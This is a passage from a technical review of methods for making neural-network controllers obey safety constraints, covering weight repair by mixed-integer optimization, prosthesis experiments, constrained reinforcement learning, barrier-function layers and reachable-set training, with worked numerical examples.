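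Worst-case margins can be very large. In the following-distance example, lowering the rear car's assumed braking from 5 to 3 m/s² while the front car keeps its 8 m/s² raises the minimum gap from 29 m to 59 m. This can happen if the front car is on dry road and the rear car is on a wet patch. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, conclude that allowing for the worst case may greatly reduce what a vehicle is permitted to do, and that in some situations safety can't be guaranteed.

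If the safety function is a trained network, its error also needs a margin. Kim and colleagues trained a network to approximate the value function for three vehicles that must not collide, a problem with too many state variables for a grid. They simulated runs from 3 million starting states and compared the closest approach in each run with the network's prediction. From the differences they calculated an offset δ such that a state with a predicted value above δ is safe with a chosen probability, and they subtracted δ from the function everywhere. Before the correction, between 0.8% and 2.2% of runs under the resulting safety filter, depending on the gain, started from states that the network had classified as safe but ended in collisions. After the correction, none did, but between 6.8% and 16% of runs started from safe states that the corrected function forbade. This share was largest at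 the highest gain, where the controller drove closest to the other vehicles.

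## Repairing a trained network's weights

A network trained before anyone wrote the output predicate will keep producing forbidden actions. An engineer can try to correct this by collecting the inputs at which the network breaks the rule, writing an acceptable target value for each, and training the network further on the enlarged data. In their prosthesis study, Majd and colleagues object that somebody has to supply those target values, and that gradient descent, which lowers the average error in small steps, doesn't guarantee compliance even at the inputs used for training. Majd and colleagues also noted in 2021 that corrections in one region can reduce accuracy in another, so that repeated rounds of training swing back and forth.

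Repair replaces the extra training with an optimization problem in which the predicate is a hard constraint.

### The repair problem

The 2021 method starts from a set of sample inputs, half from the original training domain and half from the region where the predicate applies. Sample n has an input xₙ and a target value tₙ, and the network's output there is yₙ. The method looks for new weights and biases in one layer that minimize

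Σₙ ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ

under two conditions. The output yₙ must satisfy the predicate at every sample in the region where it applies, and no weight or bias in the layer may move by more than δ from its original value. Since δ is part of the sum, the solver makes it as small as it can, and it ends up equal to the largest change.

Samples in the constrained region keep their original targets, including the forbidden ones. The error term therefore pulls each output as close to its old target as the predicate allows, and nobody has to specify an acceptable action for each state.

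An earlier repair method minimized only the weight change. Majd and colleagues object that a small change in the weights can change the network's behaviour a lot. For example, if a unit receives an input of 100, raising the weight on that input by 0.01 raises the unit's sum by 1. They therefore also minimize the error on the original data. This error is summed over samples, while δ is a single number, so with hundreds of samples the error usually outweighs δ.

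### How a prohibition affects permitted inputs

A small example shows how the constraint affects outputs at inputs it doesn't cover. A straight line, y = wx + b, stands in for the network, and the target values are 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The trained line has w = 1 and b = 0, which fits the targets exactly. A new predicate requires y to be at most 2 at x = 3.

The best line under this constraint passes through 2 at x = 3, so b = 2 − 3w. Its outputs at the other two inputs are 2 − 2w and 2 − w, and the total squared error is

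(1 − 2w)² + w² + 1

This is smallest at w = 0.4, which gives b = 0.8. Adding the weight-change term δ moves the solution to w = b = 0.5.

| x | Target | Output, minimizing error only | Output, minimizing error plus δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The squared error of 1 at x = 3 is unavoidable, because the predicate forbids the target. The rest of the error falls on inputs where the old outputs were accurate and allowed. The line has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't lower its output at x = 3 without changing its outputs elsewhere. A network with more units can make a more local change, and how well a repair limits the error it adds at other inputs depends largely on which weights it may change.

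### The optimization, step by step

Majd and colleagues change the weights of only one layer and hold the others fixed. If every weight could change at once, the output would contain products of unknown weights from different layers, and the problem would be very hard to solve. With the earlier layers fixed, the inputs to the layer being changed are known for each sample, so each unit's weighted sum z is linear in the unknown weights.

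The unit's output, a = max{0, z}, needs a switch φ like the one for an "or" in a predicate. Here φ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z always lies between a negative number m and a positive number M, the prosthesis study describes the unit by

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − m(1 − φ), a ≤ Mφ

When m = −10, M = 10 and z = 3, setting φ = 0 would require a to be at most 0 and at least 3, so φ must be 1 and a must be 3. If z is −2 instead, setting φ = 1 would require a to be at most −2 and at least 0, so φ and a must both be 0. The bounds m and M should be as tight as possible because loose bounds slow the solver. Majd and colleagues compute them by tracing the largest and smallest possible values through the network, assuming a limit on how far the weights may move.

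The layers after the freed layer have fixed weights, so their equations are linear too. But the new weights may turn any later ReLU on or off by changing its input, so each of these ReLUs also needs a switch for each sample. With 150 samples and three hidden layers of 32 units, freeing the last hidden layer requires 4,800 switches, and freeing the first requires 14,400.

The program then adds the limits on weight change, and the predicate at each sample where it applies. This gives the mixed-integer quadratic program described earlier. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches over the switch settings and discards groups of settings when it can prove that none of them beats the best repair found so far.

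Unlike earlier layers, the last layer has no ReLU after it, so letting its weights change creates no switches. If the predicate also contains no "or", the repair is an ordinary quadratic program, which a solver can usually finish quickly.

### Which layer to change

Repairing the last layer only changes how the network combines the values from the last hidden layer. Two inputs that produce the same values there will still produce the same output, even if the predicate requires different outputs. Majd and colleagues found cases in which changing the last layer could not satisfy the predicate. They did not have this problem when they repaired hidden layers.

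Restricting a repair to a single hidden layer can also be too limiting. The network y = 3 − R(3 − x), where R is the ReLU, has one hidden unit and fits the three targets of the line example. Lowering both 3s to 2 gives y = 2 − R(2 − x), whose outputs are 1, 2 and 2. This satisfies the new predicate without losing accuracy at the permitted inputs, but it requires changing both the hidden layer and the output layer. A repair that minimizes squared error and may change only one of them does no better than the straight line, whose outputs are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0.

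### The 2021 experiments

Majd and colleagues tried the method on four networks:

| Task | Hidden layers | Samples | Layer changed | Largest weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating points | 2 of 3 units | 200 | first, second or last | 0.39, 0.44 or 0.76 |
| Position of a robot arm's hand | 3 of 20 units | 500 | third or last | 0.58 or 0.80 |
| Aircraft advisories | 6 of 50 units | violations found by a verifier | last | 0.0001 and 0.001 |
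| Wheeled robot | 2 of 10 units | 100 trajectories | last | 2.45 |

In the rotation and robot-arm tasks, repairing a hidden layer gave lower errors and needed smaller weight changes than repairing the last layer. After the repair, the arm network stayed accurate for points outside the worker's space.

The aircraft network is one of 45 that approximate the look-up table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. In the region that Majd and colleagues studied, the table's advisory was either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn. They required both of these to score lower than the other three. This is stricter than necessary, since only one of the two has to score lowest, but it avoids an "or" in the constraint. The verification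 program Marabou found two clusters of inputs where the network violated this requirement, and the repair corrected all the violations in both.

These corrections took very small weight changes, probably because the predicate agreed with the table the network was supposed to reproduce. The repair there fixed a mistake, whereas the wheeled robot's repair had to make the network depart from the expert. The robot's repair needed by far the largest change, though it could alter only 22 of the network's 172 weights and biases. Weight changes in different networks aren't strictly comparable, because the same change can matter more in one network than in another.

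The repaired robot avoided the disc in the simulated trajectories that Majd and colleagues plotted, but they did not report a violation rate for a larger set of starting points. Such a test would matter because a repaired controller drives the robot along new paths, which may pass through states missing from the 100 sampled trajectories.

### Ten minutes on a powered prosthesis

Majd and colleagues tested repair more thoroughly in their 2023 study. They recorded a healthy person walking and used the data to train the ankle-angle network, which has three hidden layers of 32 units and takes the last ten leg-sensor readings as input. They repaired the network with 150 samples, some of which broke the rule, and tested the repaired network on 2,000 others. For comparison, they continued training the old network on corrected examples (fine-tuning), trained a new one from scratch (retraining) and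 applied REASSURE, an existing method that adds local patches to a network's output.

The table gives averages over 50 runs. In each cell, the first number is the share of rule-breaking inputs that the method corrected. The number after the slash is the share of previously acceptable test inputs on which the new network broke the rule.

| Method | Bounds on the angle | Limit on its rate of change | If-then rule |
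|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.19% | 93% / 0.11% |
| Fine-tuning | 97% / 0.95% | 88% / 2.47% | 72% / 0.27% |
| Retraining | 98% / 0.65% | 98% / 0.28% | 76% / 0.12% |
| REASSURE | 97% / 0% | 19% / 85% | not feasible |

For the rate limit, retraining did about as well as repair. Repair had its clearest advantage on the if-then rule, which forbids ankle angles between 1 and 3 degrees for a narrow range of thigh angles. Retraining required a person to choose an acceptable target for each violation, whereas the repair solver could choose whichever side of the gap minimized its overall objective. Repair took 2 to 8 minutes on average, compared with 8 to 25 seconds for fine-tuning. For both the rate limit and the if-then rule, changing only the last layer gave no feasible solution.

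Whatever its weights, a ReLU network's output varies continuously with its input, which makes the if-then rule difficult to satisfy everywhere. Suppose the repaired network commands 0 degrees for one input with the thigh in the restricted range and 4 degrees for another. Somewhere on the straight line between those inputs, it must command 2 degrees, which is forbidden. The network can satisfy the rule everywhere only if its commands stay on one side of the forbidden gap throughout the thigh's restricted range. Repair at 150 samples doesn't require this, although the remaining violations may lie at inputs that never occur in walking.

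The same person then walked on the device for 10 minutes, using a carbon-fibre brace that lets someone with an intact leg walk on a prosthetic ankle. The extra weight made the strides slower and less symmetrical than those in the training data, but the commands still stayed within the angle bounds and the rate limit. This is good evidence that the repair carried over to new inputs, but it comes from one person without an amputation, and the walking test didn't include the if-then rule.

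Computing time limits the method to small networks. For a network with 256 units in each hidden layer and 1,000 samples, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after 10 hours and kept the best repair found. Letting the solver change only part of a layer can shorten the repair. In a network with 64 units per layer, they tried 35 random sets of ten units, giving the solver 30 minutes to change each set. Some sets allowed no repair, but one came within 7% of the objective that a full six-hour repair achieved.

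### The guarantee covers only the samples

Majd and colleagues prove that if the solver finds a solution, the repaired network satisfies the predicate at every sampled input. This follows directly because the program includes the predicate at those inputs as a constraint. The result gives no guarantee for any other input.

The straight-line example shows how a repaired model can satisfy a rule at the sampled points and break it elsewhere. Suppose the rule y ≤ 2 applies to all x from 2.5 to 3.5, but the only sample in that range is x = 3. The repaired line with w = 0.4 and b = 0.8 gives 2 at x = 3 but 2.2 at x = 3.5, and it breaks the rule throughout the upper half of the range. Sampling both ends of the range would be enough for a straight line, but a ReLU network can have its highest output at a bend in the middle. With 40 inputs, as in the prosthesis network, no practical number of samples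 covers every combination.

The supplement to the prosthesis study describes a remedy. After each repair, a verifier searches the whole region for inputs where the network violates the predicate, and the next repair includes them as samples. If the verifier proves that no such inputs exist, the network obeys the predicate throughout the region, but the loop is not guaranteed to reach that point.

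*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) examines how hard it is to solve the stricter problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make a network produce allowed outputs for every input in a region. When a repair only has to work at a finite number of samples, a computer can check it by running the network on each one, but checking a repair for a whole region involves infinitely many inputs. If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This sets an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, but it is only conjectured to be as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

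A predicate restricts only single actions, even if it holds at every input, so Kresse and colleagues derive the constraints for their repair method, ReachECO, by analyzing the closed loop.

### Networks whose parts are easier to find

In an ordinary network, most weights influence the output over large parts of the input space. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) avoids some of this difficulty by using a two-level lattice network, which computes a set of linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups and outputs the largest of those minima. A simple example is min{x, 2}, which outputs 1, 2 and 2 at x = 1, 2 and 3, the ideal repair in the line example. Each linear function has its own row of weights, so an engineer can look up which row produced a bad action.

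The method repairs the controller at one failing state, from which it would enter the unsafe set, while preserving safety for a set of starting states that a verifier has already approved. It solves two convex problems in turn. The local problem changes the row active at the failing state as little as possible to make the next state safe. That change could make another row determine the output there, so the global problem adjusts the other rows to make the repaired one active again. The network may also use the repaired row at the approved starting states, so limits on the size of the weights bound how far the system can travel from them.

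In the test, a simulated car drove at 0.3 m/s and had to stay below the line y = 3. Santa Cruz and colleagues corrupted 25 of 1,850 training examples so that the car would steer across the line. In the failing state, the car was 1 mm from the line and heading toward it at an angle of 0.2 radians. The two problems took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds to solve, and the repaired car stayed below the line for 50 simulated steps, or half a second.

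With the reported weights, the original controller in this example turned toward the line at 0.5 radians per second in the failing state, and the repaired one turns away at 9.9 radians per second, far too fast for a real car at that speed. A car limited to 1 radian per second would move another 6 mm toward the line before it was parallel to it. For that car, the failing state is in the losing set, so the repair would have to start earlier on the route.

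The bound on travel is also very loose. Over seven steps, or 0.07 seconds, it allows for 3.25 m of movement, the full distance from the approved starting states to the line, while the car moves about 2 cm. Over a longer period, the bound would exceed that distance unless the weights were much smaller, so the method could no longer guarantee that those starting states are safe.

### Protecting starting states that already work

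*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that protects much larger sets of starting states and doesn't need a special type of network. The method divides the possible starting states into small regions, runs a verifier on each, and protects the regions that pass. It then repairs the failing regions one at a time using simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. It scores each new set of weights by the margin with which the simulated runs meet the task, and rejects any set that makes a run from a protected region fail.

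One test used an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build up speed in a valley to reach the top of a hill before a deadline.

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions verified / failing before repair | 141 / 896 | 366 / 523 |
| Failing regions repaired, with protection | 730 | 123 |
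| Failing regions repaired, without protection | 730 | 189 |
| Verified regions lost, with protection | 0 | 0 |
| Verified regions lost, without protection | 9 | 29 |

Protection had no drawback for the underwater vehicle, but in Mountain Car it left 66 more regions unrepaired. The unprotected version also finished with more verified regions in total, 485 against 469. Which result is better depends on whether the controller is already in use. If operators rely on the 366 approved regions, the unprotected version's loss of 29 of them creates a new danger in places they believed safe. If nobody has used the controller yet, the larger total may matter more.

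"Repaired" is also a weaker term than "verified", because Lu and colleagues counted a region as repaired when 100 sampled starts from it all succeeded. For the underwater vehicle, 730 regions met this standard, but the number of verified regions rose only from 141 to 173. The search protects only sampled starts, so a protected region could in principle fail the final verification, though none did in either test.

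*Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring the updated controller to reproduce a recorded set of successful runs exactly. Its method uses the original controller by default and adds separate recovery skills, each allowed to correct the action only in certain situations. The experiments cover short series of updates in simulation. Exact reproduction is easy to check, but it gives no guarantee for unrecorded runs.

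Another way to prevent side effects is to leave the old network untouched outside a box around the new hazard. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this when an obstacle appears after deployment. The system already has a barrier certificate, a function that proves the closed loop never enters the old unsafe set. Inside the box, the method first looks for a new certificate for the existing controller, which exists only if that controller already avoids the obstacle. If this fails, it changes the controller and the certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. It then checks every possible crossing into and out of the box, so the two certificates together cover the whole route.

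The method succeeded for all five new obstacles in four test systems, in tens of seconds on average, and reduced task performance by 16.2%. Retraining the whole controller failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long when it worked. However, switching controllers at the edge of the box may cause problems on hardware because the action can jump. In the prosthesis study, Majd and colleagues rejected an earlier repair method because it made the network's output discontinuous.

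### Repair through a predictive model

All these methods need either a rule about the action or equations for how the system moves. For some harms, an engineer has neither. For example, the pressure under a prosthesis wearer's heel depends on the person's gait and weight as well as the ankle command. In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) train a second network to predict quantities like this pressure, then repair the controller so that the predictions stay within limits.

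The predictive network makes the constraint nonlinear, so the mixed-integer program no longer applies. SARP instead uses gradient descent on a loss with two parts. The first is the squared gap between the new controller's actions and the old one's. The second penalizes predicted violations, and its weight increases each round until no training sample violates the limit. SARP can therefore change several layers at once and work with networks that don't use ReLUs. Unlike the solver, however, it is not guaranteed to find the best repair and cannot prove that none exists.

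In a simulated hospital, a robot learned to reach different rooms from half an hour of joystick driving. Another three hours of random driving supplied data for a network that predicts collisions one step ahead. Over 200 test runs, SARP raised the share that reached the goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of moments at which the robot kept at least 0.3 m from obstacles from 74.4% to 97.8%. Two safe reinforcement-learning methods kept that distance at more than 99% of moments, but they needed far more simulated driving than SARP, a further 18 to 30 hours, to reach the goal in 90% to 97% of runs. SARP's one-step prediction would come far too late for the car in the braking example.

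The quality of the predictive model affected task completion more than safety. When the collision model was less than 96% accurate, fewer than 90% of runs reached the goal, but the robot still kept its distance more than 94% of the time. This may be because false collision predictions rule out useful actions.

On the prosthesis, the limit was a heel pressure of 50 N/cm², and the model predicted 30 steps ahead. The repair corrected at least 99% of the violations in the test data, and the pressure stayed below the limit when one person walked on the device. On inputs that were already safe, the repair raised the error in the ankle command by 2% when the controller received pressure-sensor readings and by 30% when it did not. A controller without those readings can't easily distinguish a dangerous step from a harmless one, so it has to be more cautious in both.

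### Language models that write weights

In 2026, researchers began asking language models to write a controller's weights directly. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) gave ten independent agents running Anthropic's model Fable a trained steering network that made the tractor oscillate. Without access to a simulator, all ten correctly traced the problem to the delay between the steering command and the wheel's response, but only two of their proposals repaired the network, and three made it worse. With feedback from a simulator, Fable's repair failed on one of 512 new paths.

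The fault in this case was poor tracking, so the experiment didn't test whether a language model can enforce a prohibition. A network repaired this way also has no guarantee, even at sampled inputs. But *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that existing verification tools can check it, because it is still an ordinary neural network.

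## Training with the constraint from the start

A designer who has not yet trained the controller can build the constraint into training, whereas repair starts from a finished network. The designer can penalize violations in the training objective, add a final layer that corrects every action, or compute safe regions beforehand and train the network to stay inside them. These methods differ mainly in whether the constraint holds at every step, only after training, or only on average.

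### A price for violations

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward in unsafe states. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot controllers inside a learned simulation, objects that a fixed penalty sets no limit, so training can still favor a run that earns a high reward at an unacceptable cost. Constrained reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward, J_R(π) = E[Σ rₜ], whose expected cost, J_C(π) = E[Σ cₜ], stays within the budget d. The Lagrangian combines the two:

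L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multiplier λ to lower it. After each round, λ becomes max{0, λ + α(J_C − d)}, where α is a step size, so λ grows while J_C is above d and shrinks while J_C is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one extra network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost.

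The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that justifies one unit of cost. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route that earns 100 points but ends in a collision in 5% of runs, and a slow route that earns 90 points and never ends in a collision. Each collision adds 1 to the cost, and the budget d is 0.01, or one collision per 100 runs. Apart from the term λd, which is the same for both, the fast route scores 100 − 0.05λ and the slow one 90. The scores are equal at λ = 200, so the robot should take the fast route if λ is lower than that and the slow one if it is higher.

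The best policy within the budget takes the fast route in 20% of runs. It earns 92 points on average and collides in exactly 1% of runs. Doubling the budget would add an average of 2 points and 0.01 collisions per run, which is again 200 points per collision. The 20% policy satisfies the constraint but still causes avoidable collisions, because the constraint limits only the average, which the safe runs bring down.

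Training may not find even this policy. While λ is below 200, the robot always takes the fast route, and each update raises λ by 0.04α. Above 200, it always takes the slow route, and each update lowers λ by 0.01α. The multiplier hovers around 200 while the robot switches between routes. If training stops during a fast phase, the finished controller collides five times as often as the budget allows. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ, so the λ that minimizes it is either zero or the largest value allowed. The paper's nonlinear alternative avoids jumping between these extremes and met the budget in all six test settings, but those budgets were also averages.

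### What the average hides

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a policy that was unsafe at every step of three episodes and safe in the rest would still pass, with an average cost of 23.4.

Such tails also occur in experiments. In *SHAPO* (2026), standard methods lowered the average cost for two simulated walking robots but left a heavy tail of episodes with very high cost. The paper's method shortened the tail, as measured at the 95th percentile for one robot and the 80th for the other.

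One remedy, used in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to replace the single multiplier with a network that computes one for each state. Another method, which *CRAX* includes in its comparison, adds the remaining budget to the state so that the controller can become more cautious as it uses the budget up.

In all these methods, the network learns the cost of an action by incurring it, so they offer no protection during training. This is one reason to train in simulation. Schoellig and colleagues list model-free reinforcement learning as having no intrinsic guarantee and describe expected-cost limits as soft constraints. After training, the limit holds only on average, and only if training has converged.

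### A last layer that corrects the action

A designer who knows the equations of motion can enforce the barrier condition inside the network. The earlier layers compute an action, and the last layer outputs the closest action that satisfies the condition. When the conditions are linear, finding the closest action is a small quadratic program, which the last layer solves at every step. For the wheeled robot at (−2, −3) with heading 0 and γ = 1, the last layer reduces a speed of 1 to 0.21.

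Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, also let the network choose the gain. One of their tests concerns cars merging into a single lane, where each car must stay at least 1.8 s behind the one in front. With gap g, own speed v and front-car speed v_f, the safety function is g − 1.8v, and the barrier condition limits the acceleration u:

1.8u ≤ v_f − v + p(g − 1.8v)

The earlier layers compute both the proposed acceleration and the gain p, which must be positive. When both cars drive at 20 m/s, the limits are:

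| Gap | g − 1.8v | Highest acceleration, p = 0.5 | Highest acceleration, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 9 m | 2.5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 4 m | 1.1 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| 36 m | 0 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

Suppose the expert accelerates at 2 m/s² when the gap is 40 m. A gain of 0.5 forbids this, but training can raise the gain p to 0.9, which allows it. At 36 m, no gain allows any acceleration. Training can therefore change how early the prohibition takes effect, but can't remove it.

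Xiao and colleagues trained ten networks of each type to imitate an optimal controller. The optimal controller took 30 s to compute its answer, while BarrierNet took less than 0.01 s. The optimal controller drove exactly at the 1.8 s limit for part of the route, and BarrierNet fell slightly below the limit there because its layer enforces the condition only at the sampled moments. When the networks imitated a controller that kept away from the limit, all ten BarrierNets complied throughout. Ordinary networks could break the limit in both cases.

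In another test, a wheeled robot learned from 100 recorded trajectories around an obstacle with a 6 m radius. The researchers then enlarged the obstacle. An ordinary network kept to its old route and hit it. BarrierNet and a network with fixed gains both avoided it, and BarrierNet stayed closer to the expert's route. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (2022), Yang, Chen and colleagues also found that networks trained with a built-in safety layer performed better in closed loop than a network with a separate filter added afterwards. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) extends the method to systems whose barrier condition isn't linear in the action. For these systems, the layer chooses the action's rate of change instead, because the condition is linear in that rate.

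Since the layer corrects whatever the earlier layers output, the constraint holds during training as well as afterwards, even when the weights are still random. This depends on an accurate model and on the quadratic program having a solution. If a car drives at 30 m/s, exactly 1.8 s behind one driving at 20 m/s, the condition requires braking at 5.6 m/s² or more, and a car that can brake at most at 5 m/s² has no permitted action. A high learned gain makes such states easier to reach.

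The proof for higher-order conditions has another weakness. When p changes over time, its rate of change appears in the second step of the derivation, but Xiao and colleagues set that rate to zero, so the condition is exact only while p stays constant.

### What happens to the gradient at the limit

Training works backward through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. At the last layer, this calculation requires the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one. We get that derivative by differentiating the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at the solution of the quadratic program.

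When no limit is active, the layer leaves both the proposal and the gradient unchanged. An active limit removes part of the gradient. The wheeled robot drives at 0.21 whether the earlier layers propose 0.5 or 1, so the derivative of its actual speed with respect to the proposed speed is zero. For an action with several components, the derivative is the matrix I − nnᵀ, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to the limit. The robot's network can still learn to turn better, but it gets no gradient for its speed. At a corner where two limits meet, a network with two outputs gets no gradient at all. According to *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this can leave training stuck indefinitely.

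The executed action remains safe, but the network may keep proposing forbidden actions and rely on the layer to correct them. BarrierNet avoids part of this problem because training can also change p. At a gap of 40 m, while the limit is active, raising p by 0.1 raises the acceleration by 0.22 m/s². At 36 m, the derivative of the acceleration with respect to p is also zero.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. It compared a correction inside the network with the same correction outside it, where training doesn't differentiate through the correction. With an algorithm that learns one definite action per state, the correction inside the network did clearly worse on every task except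 the pendulum, and several training runs failed to converge.

Two additions to the loss solved this. One penalizes the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions, which pushes proposals back to the edge of the allowed set. The other estimates the total of future corrections and can push proposals into its interior. On each task, at least one of these versions matched or beat the external correction with a similar penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

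*SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer layer during training and the exact one for execution. The soft layer minimizes half the squared distance to the proposal plus κ/2 times the squared violation. For a single limit, it multiplies the part of the gradient perpendicular to the limit's boundary by 1/(1 + κ) instead of removing it. With κ = 4, the robot's proposed speed of 1 becomes 0.37, and 20% of the gradient remains. The exact layer still reduces the executed speed to 0.21.

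The tests simulated three carriers moving a shared load through gates and corridors. Adding only the exact correction cut collisions by 98.5% but lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. Adding the soft training layer brought success back to about 68%, and also coordinating the carriers' updates raised it to 71.0%. Collisions still occurred at a rate of 0.5 per thousand steps. The guarantee covers only the one-step model the layer predicts with, so errors in that model can still lead to collisions.

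### Training toward sets computed in advance

A correcting layer has to solve an optimization problem at every step. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) instead do the computationally intensive calculation before training, so the finished controller is an ordinary network.

They first plan a nominal trajectory, which serves as the controller's reference, from the start to a target region, past all obstacles. Then they compute a sequence of sets of states, working backwards from the target. The last set, Λ_N, lies inside the target region. Each earlier set Λₖ contains states near the nominal trajectory from which some available action leads into Λₖ₊₁, whatever disturbance occurs within a given range. To keep this calculation manageable, they approximate the motion as linear, subtract a bound on the error and describe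 each set as a zonotope, a convex shape with parallel opposite sides. All the sets avoid the obstacles, so a controller that always moves from one set to the next reaches the target safely. It can deviate from its reference as long as it stays within the set for each step.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable action exists, and the network still has to learn it. Xu and colleagues train a small network for each time step on states sampled from Λₖ, more than half of them near the edge, where the task is hardest. The loss measures how far the next state is from the centre of the next set, scaled so that 1 is the edge of a slightly shrunken version of that set. The shrinking leaves room for disturbances. Beyond 1, the loss adds an exponential penalty. The network's structure ensures that it outputs the nominal action whenever the system is exactly on the nominal trajectory.

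The test used a simulated car with three obstacles and three starting regions. Training took 7 to 9 minutes for each region. All 1,000 test runs from each region reached the target without entering an unsafe state, even though the random disturbances were up to three times as large as specified. In one case, Xu and colleagues enlarged the starting region by 10%, 20% and 30%, and all the runs still succeeded.

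They use conformal prediction to turn these results into a guarantee. Each run gets a score for how far it strayed outside a series of safe boxes or missed the target, and all 1,000 runs scored zero. If a new run comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The chance that it scores above zero is therefore at most 1 in 1,001, which gives a confidence level of 99.9%.

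This guarantee applies only after training, and only to random disturbances that are independent from step to step. It does not cover a steady crosswind that pushes the car toward an obstacle, even if each push is small. At a failure rate just under 0.1%, a fleet making 1,000 runs a day would still average almost one failed run daily. Xu and colleagues state that the network itself has no formal guarantee, because proving one over so many steps is impractical with current tools.

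Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, divide the state space into cells. For each cell, they calculate a region that contains every state the robot could reach from it under the current network, and they add that region's overlap with the unsafe set to the loss. Any overlap that remains after training gives a worst-case bound on the violation.

### When a finite number of samples is enough

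Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, ask whether training alone can produce a network that satisfies the constraints from every permitted starting state. Differentiable predictive control trains the network without an expert to imitate. It simulates the network and a known model of the system together for many steps, adds up the tracking error and the penalties for constraint violations, and differentiates the total with respect to the network's weights.

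Their proof uses the stepwise barrier condition, under which the safety function h may lose at most a fraction η of its value per step. The margin in state x is

r(x) = h(next state) − (1 − η)h(x)

and the condition holds if r is positive. Suppose r = 0.1 at a training state, and r changes by at most L = 2 for each unit of distance in the state space. The condition then also holds everywhere within 0.1/2 = 0.05 of that state. Each training state is thus the centre of a ball in which the network is known to comply. The reachable part of the safe set is closed and bounded, so by the Heine–Borel theorem a finite number of such balls can cover it. If the training states provide a cover at every time step, the network satisfies the constraints from every starting state in the set, without any correction while it runs.

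Wu and Drgoňa train in two stages to obtain positive margins. The first stage uses ordinary penalties to bring the trajectories roughly into the safe set. The second uses a loss that includes −log r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero, and a temporary allowance that permits early violations. Training can stop once the allowance is zero at every sample.

The proof assumes that a trajectory with positive margins exists from every starting state. This excludes the losing set and the edge of the largest safe set. A car at 20 m/s and exactly 40 m from an obstacle must brake fully to avoid it, which keeps its leftover distance at zero, so r = 0 and the ball is a single point. The result can apply to smaller safe sets, such as the states from which braking at 3 m/s² is enough, because a car at the edge of such a set can brake harder and move back inside.

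Wu and Drgoňa call their theorem an existence result, and it doesn't give a practical number of samples. Ten balls of radius 0.05 can cover a line of length 1, but covering a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3 × 10¹⁵. Wu and Drgoňa also argue that adding samples can only lower the chance of a violation, since each sample adds a ball. But training on more samples changes the network, which can shrink the balls around the earlier samples.

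In the simulations, violations fell with more data. A wheeled robot stopped hitting obstacles on 1,000 unseen maps once it had trained on 1,000 others. For an unstable system with two state variables, training from 50 starting states stabilized 96.4% of test runs, and training from 100 stabilized all of them. A 12-dimensional quadcopter model settled at its hovering point in all 2,000 test runs after training from only 16 starting states. Sixteen balls per time step would have to be very large to cover its reachable states, so the theorem doesn't explain this success, which is evidence that the network generalizes well. The deterministic guarantee applies only after training and only if someone has checked the cover.

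## Correcting the action or the reference while the controller runs

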